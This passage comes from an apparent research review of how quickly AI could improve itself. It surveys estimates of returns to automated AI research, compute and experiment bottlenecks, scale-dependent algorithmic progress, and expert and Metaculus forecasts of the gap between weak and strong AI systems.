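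If *r* stayed at 1.2, software would become infinitely good after about nine months. But software has limits, since no program could make a pocket calculator think like a top scientist. So *r* must eventually fall below 1, and the length of the gap depends partly on how much software improves before then.

### Estimates of r

Before AI does all the research, researchers can estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of human research effort. For example, if software doubled every nine months and research effort doubled every twelve, *r* would be 12/9, or about 1.3.

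Eth and Davidson took central estimates for five fields from Epoch AI:

| Field | *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Learning games from less data | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Solving logical formulas | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |

Eth and Davidson gave the most weight to computer vision, the closest of the five to today's leading AI. The computation needed to train a vision system to a given accuracy halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of people who published in the field, and its 90% range for *r* was 0.8 to 2.4. The number of chips available to researchers grew during those years, which would not happen in a loop that runs on software alone. Allowing for this, Eth and Davidson lowered their best guess for *r* to between 0.5 and 2.

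*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) later estimated *r* at 1.9 for language models (range 1.1 to 3.2) and 1.3 for computer vision (range 0.7 to 2.1). Ho and Whitfill stressed that their measures of research effort and its results were very imperfect.

The most prominent use of these estimates is in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The group averaged Ho and Whitfill's results and got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling of software takes 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they calculated that progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half.

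That result also depends on λ. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe because researchers often duplicate each other's work and have to share chips. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) puts the equivalent exponent at only 0.3. With that figure and the same *r*, the tenfold increase in pace would take about six years instead of a year and a half. An estimate of *r* above 1 therefore implies that progress would accelerate, but not necessarily quickly.

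Chan and colleagues list several reasons why the estimates of *r* may be wrong. Some of the best ideas of the past decade, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, work well only with a lot of computation. If computing power had not grown, researchers would have gained less from such ideas, so past data probably make *r* look too high. Other problems would make *r* look too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and they may undervalue gains in ability, because even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one.

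### How far the acceleration could go

Davidson and Houlden simulated what would happen after AI took over all AI research at a company whose supply of chips stayed fixed. The first such AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast. The simulation draws its four main inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
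| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| *r* at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement before the ceiling, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Exponent on the amount of AI labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The ceiling is the best that software could ever do with a given amount of computation. To estimate it, Davidson and Houlden started with human learning. They put the computation a brain does in 30 years at about 10^24 operations, and assumed that training the first fully automated AI researcher would take about 10^28. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be a gain of four orders of magnitude, and they widened this estimate to a range of two to six.

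Davidson and Houlden then guessed that AI could learn another four to ten orders of magnitude more efficiently than a person. They reason that people see little data for the size of their brains, that even experts spend only part of the day studying their subject, and that brains can't copy what they learn directly to one another. They acknowledge that this estimate involves a lot of guesswork. In the simulation, *r* falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling.

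The median of 1.2 for *r* also comes from a chain of judgements. Davidson and Houlden began with 1.4 for computer vision and doubled it because more efficient training produces more capable models as well as cheaper ones. They raised the result to 4 for improvements made after the main training. Then they cut it to 3 because researchers would not have a growing supply of chips for experiments, to 1.7 because there would be no larger machines to invent new methods for, and to 1.2 because researchers will have found more of the easy ideas by 2030. The median could easily have come out on either side of 1, since it would have been about 0.6 without the doubling and about 2.1 without the cut for the lack of larger machines.

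The simulation gave these chances that AI would make several years of progress, at the recent pace, in a much shorter time:

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

Three years is about the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, or between ChatGPT and OpenAI's o3. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has produced half of recent progress and computing power the other half. Without new chips, three years of overall progress would therefore require six years' worth of software progress.

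Most of this compression typically comes from the initial speed-up rather than from sustained acceleration. If every input takes its median value, software progress starts at eight times the old pace, rises to only about 1.2 times that starting level, and then slows. AI makes a little over three years of progress in the first year, compared with four if software progress had stayed at eight times the old pace. Sustained acceleration matters more for the 20% chance of ten years of progress in one, which requires a distant ceiling and an *r* that stays high for a long time.

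The evidence for the initial speed-up is thin too. Much of it consists of guesses by a handful of researchers at AI companies. In a comment on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a reader worried that the formal presentation would make the inputs seem better supported than they are, and saw no justification for the exponent on labour. Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence about how much researchers get in each other's way. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers. They estimate very roughly that it gives a 20% chance of progress faster than in *AI 2027*.

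### Better AI and cheaper AI

The standard model treats doubling the number of AI researchers as equivalent to making them better. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this lets quantity substitute for any amount of quality. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

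Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks and tracks two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much research AI produces per unit of computation on the tasks it can do. Tadepalli holds the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power fixed.

Progress can keep accelerating only if both efficiency and capability improve. If only efficiency improves, the company gets more work done on the tasks AI can already do, but the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress. If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks with the same amount of computation, so each task gets less AI labour.

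Each kind of progress has a return that plays the role of *r*:

efficiency return = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

capability return = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research effort)

The quantity σ measures how easily extra work on some tasks makes up for a lack of work on others. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, halving the share of tasks that only people can do raises the limit on research almost sixfold. The company reaches that limit only if it has unlimited AI labour for the other tasks, so it still needs gains in efficiency. In the long run, progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1.

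### How close the two returns are to 1

The efficiency return is simple to calculate but hard to measure. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency doubles about every 9 months and the staff of leading AI companies doubles about every 9.7 months. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a return of 1.07.

The capability return takes more steps to estimate because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. Tadepalli then uses the timed tasks in METR's test to estimate the mix of short and long tasks in research, which implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. METR found that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and excludes the rest because it came from computing power. The resulting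 capability return is 3.45.

To account for the uncertainty, Tadepalli drew every input at random from a range of plausible values, 200,000 times:

| Return | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the simulations, which therefore ended in a software intelligence explosion. Capability alone improved fast enough in another 37%, and efficiency alone in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because that figure depends on how wide a range each input has.

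The capability return is probably too high. The 60% figure comes from just 15 tasks longer than four hours, none of which took people more than 18.5 hours. Including every task longer than one hour would lower the estimate to about 30% of the remaining work automated per doubling of the horizon. A task's length is also a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. An experienced researcher may need ten minutes to decide which experiment to run next, and under Tadepalli's method, that decision would count as automated long ago.

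Company records provide a rough check on Tadepalli's capability return of 3.45. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, which show that AI did 1% of research and development work by itself in March 2026 and 26% in August, with people supervising only in broad terms. The remaining share therefore fell from 99% to 74% in five months. On Tadepalli's other assumptions, that pace gives a capability return of about 1. Five months at one company is very little data, and AI may be able to do tasks that staff still supervise closely. Still, capability might be as much of a constraint as efficiency.

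Efficiency is the largest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's results. Learning its true rate of growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency ended in an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. The central estimate combines four sources:

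| Basis of the estimate | Growth in efficiency per year | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running models that reach a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1/2 |
| Computation needed to train language models | 2.7-fold | 1/6 |
| Computation needed to train vision systems | 2.5-fold | 1/6 |
| Training gains that would also have helped small models | 1.1-fold | 1/6 |

The last estimate is an outlier. It comes from retraining older designs with and without particular improvements, which showed that most of the gains since 2012 depended on training models with more computation. Leaving this estimate out raises the efficiency return from 1.07 to about 1.26. But if it is the right one for a company with a fixed number of chips, the return is only about 0.1, which rules out an explosion.

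The estimate also depends on the denominator, research effort. Tadepalli counts the staff of leading AI companies, who have more than doubled each year. Research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector have grown by only about 23% a year, which would put the efficiency return above 4. Counting chips for experiments as part of research effort would lower the return to 0.8. There is a case for the sector-wide figure, because Tadepalli's main measure of efficiency uses openly available models, which come from many companies. Nobody has settled what should count as research effort, so even perfect data on efficiency would leave *r* uncertain.

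Whether a return is just above or just below 1 also matters less for the gap than the word "explosion" suggests. In Tadepalli's model, a return of 1.07 eventually makes progress only about 5% faster each time total research doubles. For the pace to double, total research would have to double about 14 times. The condition also concerns the very long run, so progress could speed up for a while, perhaps long enough for AI to reach the strong system, even if one of the returns were below 1.

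Tadepalli's model also leaves out some possible sources of acceleration. People always do some share of the research in the model, and an AI with better judgement than any human researcher counts only as a more efficient worker. Such judgement drives most of the acceleration in the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

### What the 2026 evidence adds

All these estimates of *r* come from years when people did nearly all the research. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, gives some evidence about the loop itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages and asks what the finding says about each:

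better models → more research labour → more total research effort → better models

He changed his mind most about the first stage. AI's contribution to research labour grew quickly while Anthropic's models improved by only about two years' worth of progress at the old rate. He would have expected that much extra labour to require much better models.

He thinks the second stage is only slightly stronger than he had believed. Total research effort includes computing power for experiments, so extra labour might add little without more chips. METR found that progress sped up even though training compute did not grow faster, which counts against the most extreme version of this worry. The finding doesn't rule out milder versions, in which a shortage of chips stops progress from accelerating beyond several times today's pace. It also doesn't show how well researchers would do if they could no longer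 train larger models, since some new methods work only at larger scales.

On the third stage, Davidson notes that some of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, not from more effort. This suggests to him that each unit of effort produces more improvement than he had thought. In his view, people who doubt that AI caused the speed-up should change their minds more about this stage, because something must explain the faster pace, though the explanation could also be faster growth in hiring or in chips for experiments.

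His reasoning on the third stage depends on why progress got easier. If reinforcement learning was the cause, as nostalgebraist argues, the gain may have happened only once. Effort would have been unusually productive while companies adopted the new method, and could become less productive again once they had made the easiest improvements.

Also, for a given speedup, the stronger the first stage is, the weaker the second must be. Suppose AI doubled Anthropic's pace. If it did so by multiplying research labour by ten, the first stage is very strong but the second is fairly weak, because ten times the labour only doubled the pace. If labour only tripled, the second stage is stronger and the first weaker. Cotra's estimate of labour relies on an assumption about the second stage, so it can't serve as independent evidence for both.

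Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion is now more likely than he had thought, but that "It could still go either way". He is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project seems to be. Chan and colleagues, writing before METR published its assessment, judged that AI's contribution was not yet large enough to trigger an explosion but was probably getting close.

### A large speed-up without lasting acceleration

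The gap could be short even if *r* is below 1, because a company that automates its research gains a lot of labour at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10^13 tokens, or pieces of text, a day. Models in one test produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks with an eight-hour limit. If AI could do eight hours of expert work with that many tokens, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, though the true number might be ten times larger or smaller.

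The first AI able to do the research might need a lot of computation. Eth and Davidson note that if it had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. They expect the amount of computation needed to fall soon after companies automate research, so this would delay the speed-up without preventing it.

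Even slowing progress could be fast by today's standards. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, the first software doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, so each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. Software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. They compare this very roughly with the yearly improvement of today's best systems, which includes gains from more and better chips.

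In the first version of *Updates from METR report*, Davidson estimated that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, even without further acceleration. A strong system ten years away at the old pace would then arrive in about three to five years. With Davidson and Houlden's median speed-up, software would improve eight times as fast. If computing power kept growing at its old rate, overall progress would be 4.5 times as fast, and the same ten years of progress would take about two years and three months.

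## Evidence of limits from compute, experiments and the physical world

AI systems that do research and find new ideas eight times as fast still have to test them, and tests need chips, which a company can't copy the way it copies an AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists four things that could run short while AI improves AI: human labour for the tasks AI can't do, chips for experiments, chips to run the AI systems doing the research, and chips to train the next model. A shortage of any of them would slow the growth of AI's abilities and lengthen the gap. Other obstacles, such as slow drug trials or a lack of users for new software, mostly delay AI's effects on the world.

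### Chips for experiments

Two inputs are *substitutes* if plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other, and *complements* if it can't. More thinking can replace some experiments if researchers use it to design better ones. But if every promising idea needs a large test run in the end, extra researchers will mostly wait for chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. A common formula, here with equal weights, is

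research effort = (½ × chips^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Suppose chips and labour both start at 1 and only labour grows. If ρ is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero, and research effort can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times its starting level:

| σ | ρ | Most that unlimited labour could multiply research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0 or more | No limit |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 |
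| 0.71 | −0.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | −3 | 1.3 |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers the case where ρ is −0.2, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would speed up software progress about 30-fold. Economists would call that limit a bottleneck, but it would still allow ten years' worth of software progress in about four months. With a twofold limit, the gap would last years. The length of the gap therefore depends on how strongly chips and labour complement each other, not just on whether they do.

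Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from what AI companies buy. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies respond by using far more computing power per researcher, that suggests computing power can replace much of the researchers' work. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each of one company in one year. The estimate of σ was 2.58, which would make computing power and researchers strong substitutes. At that value, companies use about six times as much computing power per researcher when researchers become twice as expensive relative to chips.

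But researchers may need experiments close in size to the best current models. These models have grown so quickly that the price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages, even though chips have become cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted large experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

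Under the σ estimate of 2.58, a software intelligence explosion is possible if returns to research are high enough, but under the estimate near zero, it requires ideas to get *easier* to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find, a fixed staff of humans could also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI's spending on it in 2024 was a third of its spending on training, and applied that ratio to every company and year. In the second calculation, this assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. They warn that the result could be "badly wrong" if it did. Pricing chips differently lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which changes the result from substitutes to complements.

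A fixed supply of chips could prevent an explosion even in the borderline case where σ is 1 and labour has no upper limit. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research effort at AI companies, compared with the half that Cotra assumed. If chips are fixed, only the third from labour can grow, so they divide their estimates of *r* by three. For language models, *r* falls from 1.9 to about 0.6, so each doubling of software takes longer than the last.

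There are good arguments against the pessimistic estimates. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, researchers can run a thousand times as many experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu allow for this in their model, but they assume that researchers' skill at learning from small experiments is fixed. An AI that kept getting better at this would in effect keep increasing the number of experiments it could run.

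The formula is also symmetrical, so a low limit on what labour can add implies an equally low limit on what chips can add. If σ were 0.5, a company that kept its staff and bought a million times as many chips would only double its pace. That is hard to believe, given that these companies spend most of their research money on computing. METR also foresaw no significant bottleneck at Anthropic in the next year. A limit of several times today's pace remains plausible, and would be low enough to matter a great deal.

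Time also limits progress, because experiments take time to run and some can't begin until others have finished. Ho and Whitfill point out that the standard growth model leaves this out, so it lets software improve without limit in five minutes if enough researchers work on it.

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have got most of what they can from existing data, and that experiments are the best next step. A company could, for example, give its researchers randomly chosen computing budgets. If those with a tenth of the chips found nearly as many useful improvements as the others, a fixed supply of chips would be only a weak constraint. Researchers could also check how often improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. Ho and Whitfill doubt that these experiments would settle the question, partly because a full-scale test needs as many chips as training a leading model,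 so only a few companies could run one. A reader of the article objected that it would be better to study the obstacles to automating research directly, such as how well AI learns from few examples. That approach addresses when AI could do the research, whereas Ho and Whitfill's addresses how much faster research would then go.

### Improvements that need larger models

More experiments of the same size may not be enough, because some improvements help much more in large models than in small ones. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions responsible.

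They first trained small models with and without the improvements. Most improvements individually made training less than twice as efficient, and together the ones they tested made it only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap.

The researchers then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the main design before it, at a range of sizes. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer. To reach a higher level, it needed 29 times as much. The researchers extended this trend to the much larger training runs of 2023:

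| Source of the gain | Gain in efficiency at the scale of 2023 |
|---|---|
| Switching from LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold |
| A better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more data | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that help equally at every size | 2.6-fold |
| All together | About 3,360-fold |

The first two gains depend on scale and account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. In a small training run of 10^16 operations, all the progress since 2012 might amount to only about a 20-fold gain, which is less than hardware improves in a decade.

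Much of what forecasters count as software progress might therefore not have happened without more chips. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger models that all use the same algorithms. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as the training runs grow, but it doesn't grow at all when compared with an ordinary transformer.

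Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates how much difference this makes, using somewhat different figures from the same research. Algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months as training runs grew, but would have doubled about every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations. Applying the same correction to Ho and Whitfill's *r* for language models would lower it from 1.9 to about 1.0, before allowing for a shortage of experiments.

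The same finding could also make an explosion more likely. If each larger scale opens up a new set of useful algorithms, progress at small scales reveals little about what remains to be found at large ones. An AI working with training runs of 10^32 operations might find many methods that don't help at 10^27. Larger runs also make a good idea easier to recognise, since even a badly built transformer would now beat an LSTM easily. Forethought therefore leaves open whether the finding makes an explosion more or less likely. On balance, the evidence seems to favour a longer gap, because experiments support the claim that past progress depended on scale, while the idea that many methods remain to be found at today's scale is conjecture.

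The largest transformers that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, so the figures for 2023 extrapolate far beyond their experiments. They also left out reinforcement learning, which Forethought considers probably the largest single source of recent gains. Forethought expects reinforcement learning to depend on scale too, but has found no conclusive evidence of this.

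### What happens if compute grows more slowly

Companies have doubled and redoubled their computing power while models improved, and they can't do so at the same rate forever. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated what a slowdown would do to METR's time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute and the quality of the algorithms, and better algorithms come only from experiments, which also need chips. It follows that

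growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of research and training compute

If compute grows half as fast, time horizons take twice as long to double. A partial test of this compared models within the open families Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which uses the same algorithms at several sizes. Within a family, ten times as much training compute gave a time horizon roughly 2.8 times as long. The relationship was nearly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, though it flattened somewhat among the largest models.

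Under OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in 2025, growth in compute slows from about 2028. If the rule is applied to these projections, a horizon of one working month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies.

A slowdown delays more distant milestones longer because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. It can therefore lengthen the gap without delaying the weak system. If a strong system needs seven more doublings of compute than the weak one and each doubling takes four months, the gap is 28 months. If the growth rate of compute halves after the first three doublings, the last four take eight months each, and the gap becomes 44 months.

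The main weakness of the forecast is that it leaves out the mechanism behind a fast takeoff. In its model, algorithms improve only through more computing power, so adding AI researchers doesn't speed up progress, however many there are. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and present the forecast as conditional on no software intelligence explosion. In a version that includes human researchers, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But the number of human researchers grows slowly, so this version doesn't show what a sudden large increase in AI labour would do.

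The forecast is also out of date. It started from time horizons that doubled every seven months, but by November 2026 they were growing almost twice as fast. At that pace, models would reach a horizon of one working month in 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The rule behind the forecast also looks doubtful, because METR found that Anthropic's models were improving faster without faster growth in training compute. The rule could still hold only if compute for experiments had grown much faster. A slowdown in chips would still matter if the strong system were many doublings away and AI's help with research had levelled off.

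### Tests in the physical world

An AI can't speed up cell growth or particle collisions by reasoning more. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses a simulation to argue that this limits how quickly even a superintelligence could develop new physical technology.

In the simulation, an agent chooses which hypothesis to test next. Its intelligence, β, is the probability that it identifies the most productive one, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share *q* of the hypotheses is productive, the chance that the next test is useful is

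β + (1 − β) × *q*

If half the hypotheses are productive, a superintelligent agent with a β of 0.9 has a 95% chance and an ordinary agent with a β of 0.1 has a 55% chance, so the superintelligent agent is only 1.7 times as fast. If one in a hundred is productive, the chances are 90% and 11%, and the superintelligent agent is about eight times as fast. Its speed advantage cannot exceed a factor of 0.9/0.1, or 9.

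Luuk ran this on several simulated problems. In an easy one with no useless hypotheses added, the superintelligent agent finished 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary one. With three useless hypotheses for every real one, it finished 7.5 times as fast. The superintelligent agent took about 12 steps in the first case and 13 in the second, so its advantage grew because the ordinary agent wasted more time.

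Luuk sees a dilemma for people who expect a fast takeoff, because great intelligence gives a large advantage only on problems with many wrong turns, and in the physical world those problems tend to need slow experiments. In a version where each test took a hundred times as long, the superintelligent agent was 8.9 times as fast as the ordinary one. But even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in a similar digital problem.

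The claim that hard problems have slow tests is based on examples such as the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012. The simulation does not show this. Its multipliers of 1.8 and 7.5 both come from versions with quick tests.

The limit of 9 also depends on the setup, because it is the ratio of the two values of β. When Luuk gave the weaker agent a β of 0.009, the limit rose to 100 and the measured advantage to 55. Intelligence in the simulation affects only the choice of what to test. Real researchers can also design one experiment that rules out a hundred hypotheses, run many tests at once, or replace a test with a calculation, and a superintelligence would presumably be better at all of these. These objections don't affect the modest claim that some tests take a minimum amount of time, whoever designs them.

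Luuk concedes that digital work is an exception, since it can combine hard problems with fast tests. AI research is mostly digital, and its slow tests are training runs, so the argument has little bearing on how soon AI could replace AI researchers. It is more relevant to what happens afterwards, but Luuk is arguing only against takeoffs that last minutes to a couple of weeks. A two-year gap would leave time for many laboratory experiments.

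A lack of data from real work may be a more serious obstacle to closing the last part of the gap between weak and strong systems. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of records of people doing every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It accepts that today's algorithms would need a huge amount of data to automate the whole economy, but argues that AI would first develop better algorithms that learn from much less.

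That answer assumes AI can already do AI research well. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports the view of Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, that the shortage applies to this first step too. Designing experiments, judging which ideas are promising and coordinating dozens of projects all take real experience to learn. If Reed is right, better algorithms can't solve the problem in time for the first step, and companies will have to collect the experience slowly. But companies already have extensive records of their own research, so this shortage should be less severe than the one in medicine or law.

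### Bottlenecks that move

When AI speeds up one stage of a job, the next stage often becomes the slow one. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured this with data on more than 100,000 software developers. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. The tools were of three kinds: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. These are the estimated effects of adopting all three:

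| Measure of output | Level after adoption, as a multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for a project) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. People still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to publish. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next, which makes the two strong complements. New apps have also become more common on four app marketplaces, but their total use in the first three months has not increased on any of them.

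Part of this shortfall could disappear as AI takes over the later stages. Autocomplete raised releases by 10%, and agents that work alongside developers raised them by 20%. Demirer and colleagues expect the effect to depend on whether future AI writes code that needs less review or does more of the reviewing itself. Low use of new apps is a different kind of limit, because it comes from the limited time people have for apps and doesn't stop the next model from being better.

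The same pattern exists inside Anthropic, where the amount of code has grown far more than the pace of progress. But METR measured the finished models, so its estimate of the speed-up already accounts for these losses.

The bottleneck in science is also shifting towards testing. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed over 600 scientists, who estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week and said they spend most of that time on more research. They also reported more untested hypotheses and a strong need for ways to check AI's output. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, reports that nearly half have a growing backlog. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validation the new bottleneck in science. A growing backlog is evidence that ideas are arriving faster than scientists can test them, though scientists may also be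 testing more ideas than before.

Whether such a backlog lengthens the gap depends on what is waiting to be tested. A backlog of training methods at an AI company slows the growth of AI ability, because one of those methods might produce the next model. A backlog of drug candidates mostly delays AI's effects on health, since an AI could already be better than any expert at choosing drugs and planning trials while patients waited years for the results. Slow physical tests lengthen the gap mainly when the strong system must be able to do physical work, as in the Metaculus question.

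## What experts and forecasters have predicted

Some surveys ask experts directly how long the gap will be. Müller and Bostrom ran the best-known one in 2012 and 2013 and published it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of that point, and within 30 years.

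| Group | Responses | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of about 250 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 of the most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| Everyone | 170 of about 550 | 10% | 75% |

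The answers from all respondents imply a median gap of 19 years if the probability rises from 10% to 75% by the same amount every year, and 11 years if it rises by the same amount each time the number of years doubles. For the most-cited authors, the median gap is 30 years.

The overall figure depends heavily on who replied. People at conferences on general AI, who tend to think it is achievable, gave 42% of the responses. About two thirds of responses came from people at events that Müller or Bostrom had helped to organise. Some sceptics refused to answer, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether the others would have disagreed. They describe the survey as a way to gauge opinion, not as a source of well-founded predictions.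 The most-cited authors knew more about AI, but in 2013 nobody had seen a system close to the weak end of the gap.

### Larger surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has put similar questions to researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its surveys measure the gap from a later point, when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the first survey, in 2016, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of that point. Müller and Bostrom also got 10%, though their gap started and ended at lower levels of capability. The figures may match only because researchers write "10%" when they think something is unlikely.

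Answers to these surveys can also change greatly with the wording. In 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every *occupation*, it reached 50% only in 2116, compared with 2164 in the survey a year earlier. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates for tasks and occupations should be close together. Since changing one word can move the answer by 69 years, a difference of a few years between two estimates of the gap means very little.

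A newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys the same experts repeatedly. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. One commenter argued that this summary misreports the experts' answers. Even if the summary is accurate, the forecast only covers when very capable AI might exist. Someone could expect such AI by 2030 and still think the gap between weak and strong systems had opened years earlier.

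### Metaculus's estimates

The question that casens wrote for Metaculus asks for the gap in months. It runs from a system that passes the checklist of four tests to one that can match the best humans at anything, physical work included. The middle half of the probability lies between the two quartiles:

| Date | Forecasters | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 283 | 12 months | 42 months | 142 months |
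| July 2025 | 320 | 8 months | 30 months | 120 months |
| October 2025 | 332 | 9 months | 33 months | 135 months |
| October 2026 | 357 | 8 months | 28 months | 117 months |

The median fell by almost a third in the first eight months and has changed little since. Forecasters have become no more certain, as the upper quartile was about 12 times the lower one in November 2024 and about 14 times in October 2026. The distribution also has a long tail, with forecasters answering the question by casens giving a 12% chance in July 2025 that the gap would exceed fifty years.

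Metaculus forecasters also predict dates, which fit poorly with the direct estimates of the gap. In October 2026, the median date was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 2030, 38 months later, for the first general AI, which has to meet a harder standard. An AI that matches the best humans at everything should not come before the first general AI, yet the direct estimate put it only 28 months after the weakly general one. A year earlier, the median date for the first general AI was June 2033, 69 months after the weakly general one. The interval between the two dates shrank by 45% in a year, while the direct estimate shrank by only 14%.

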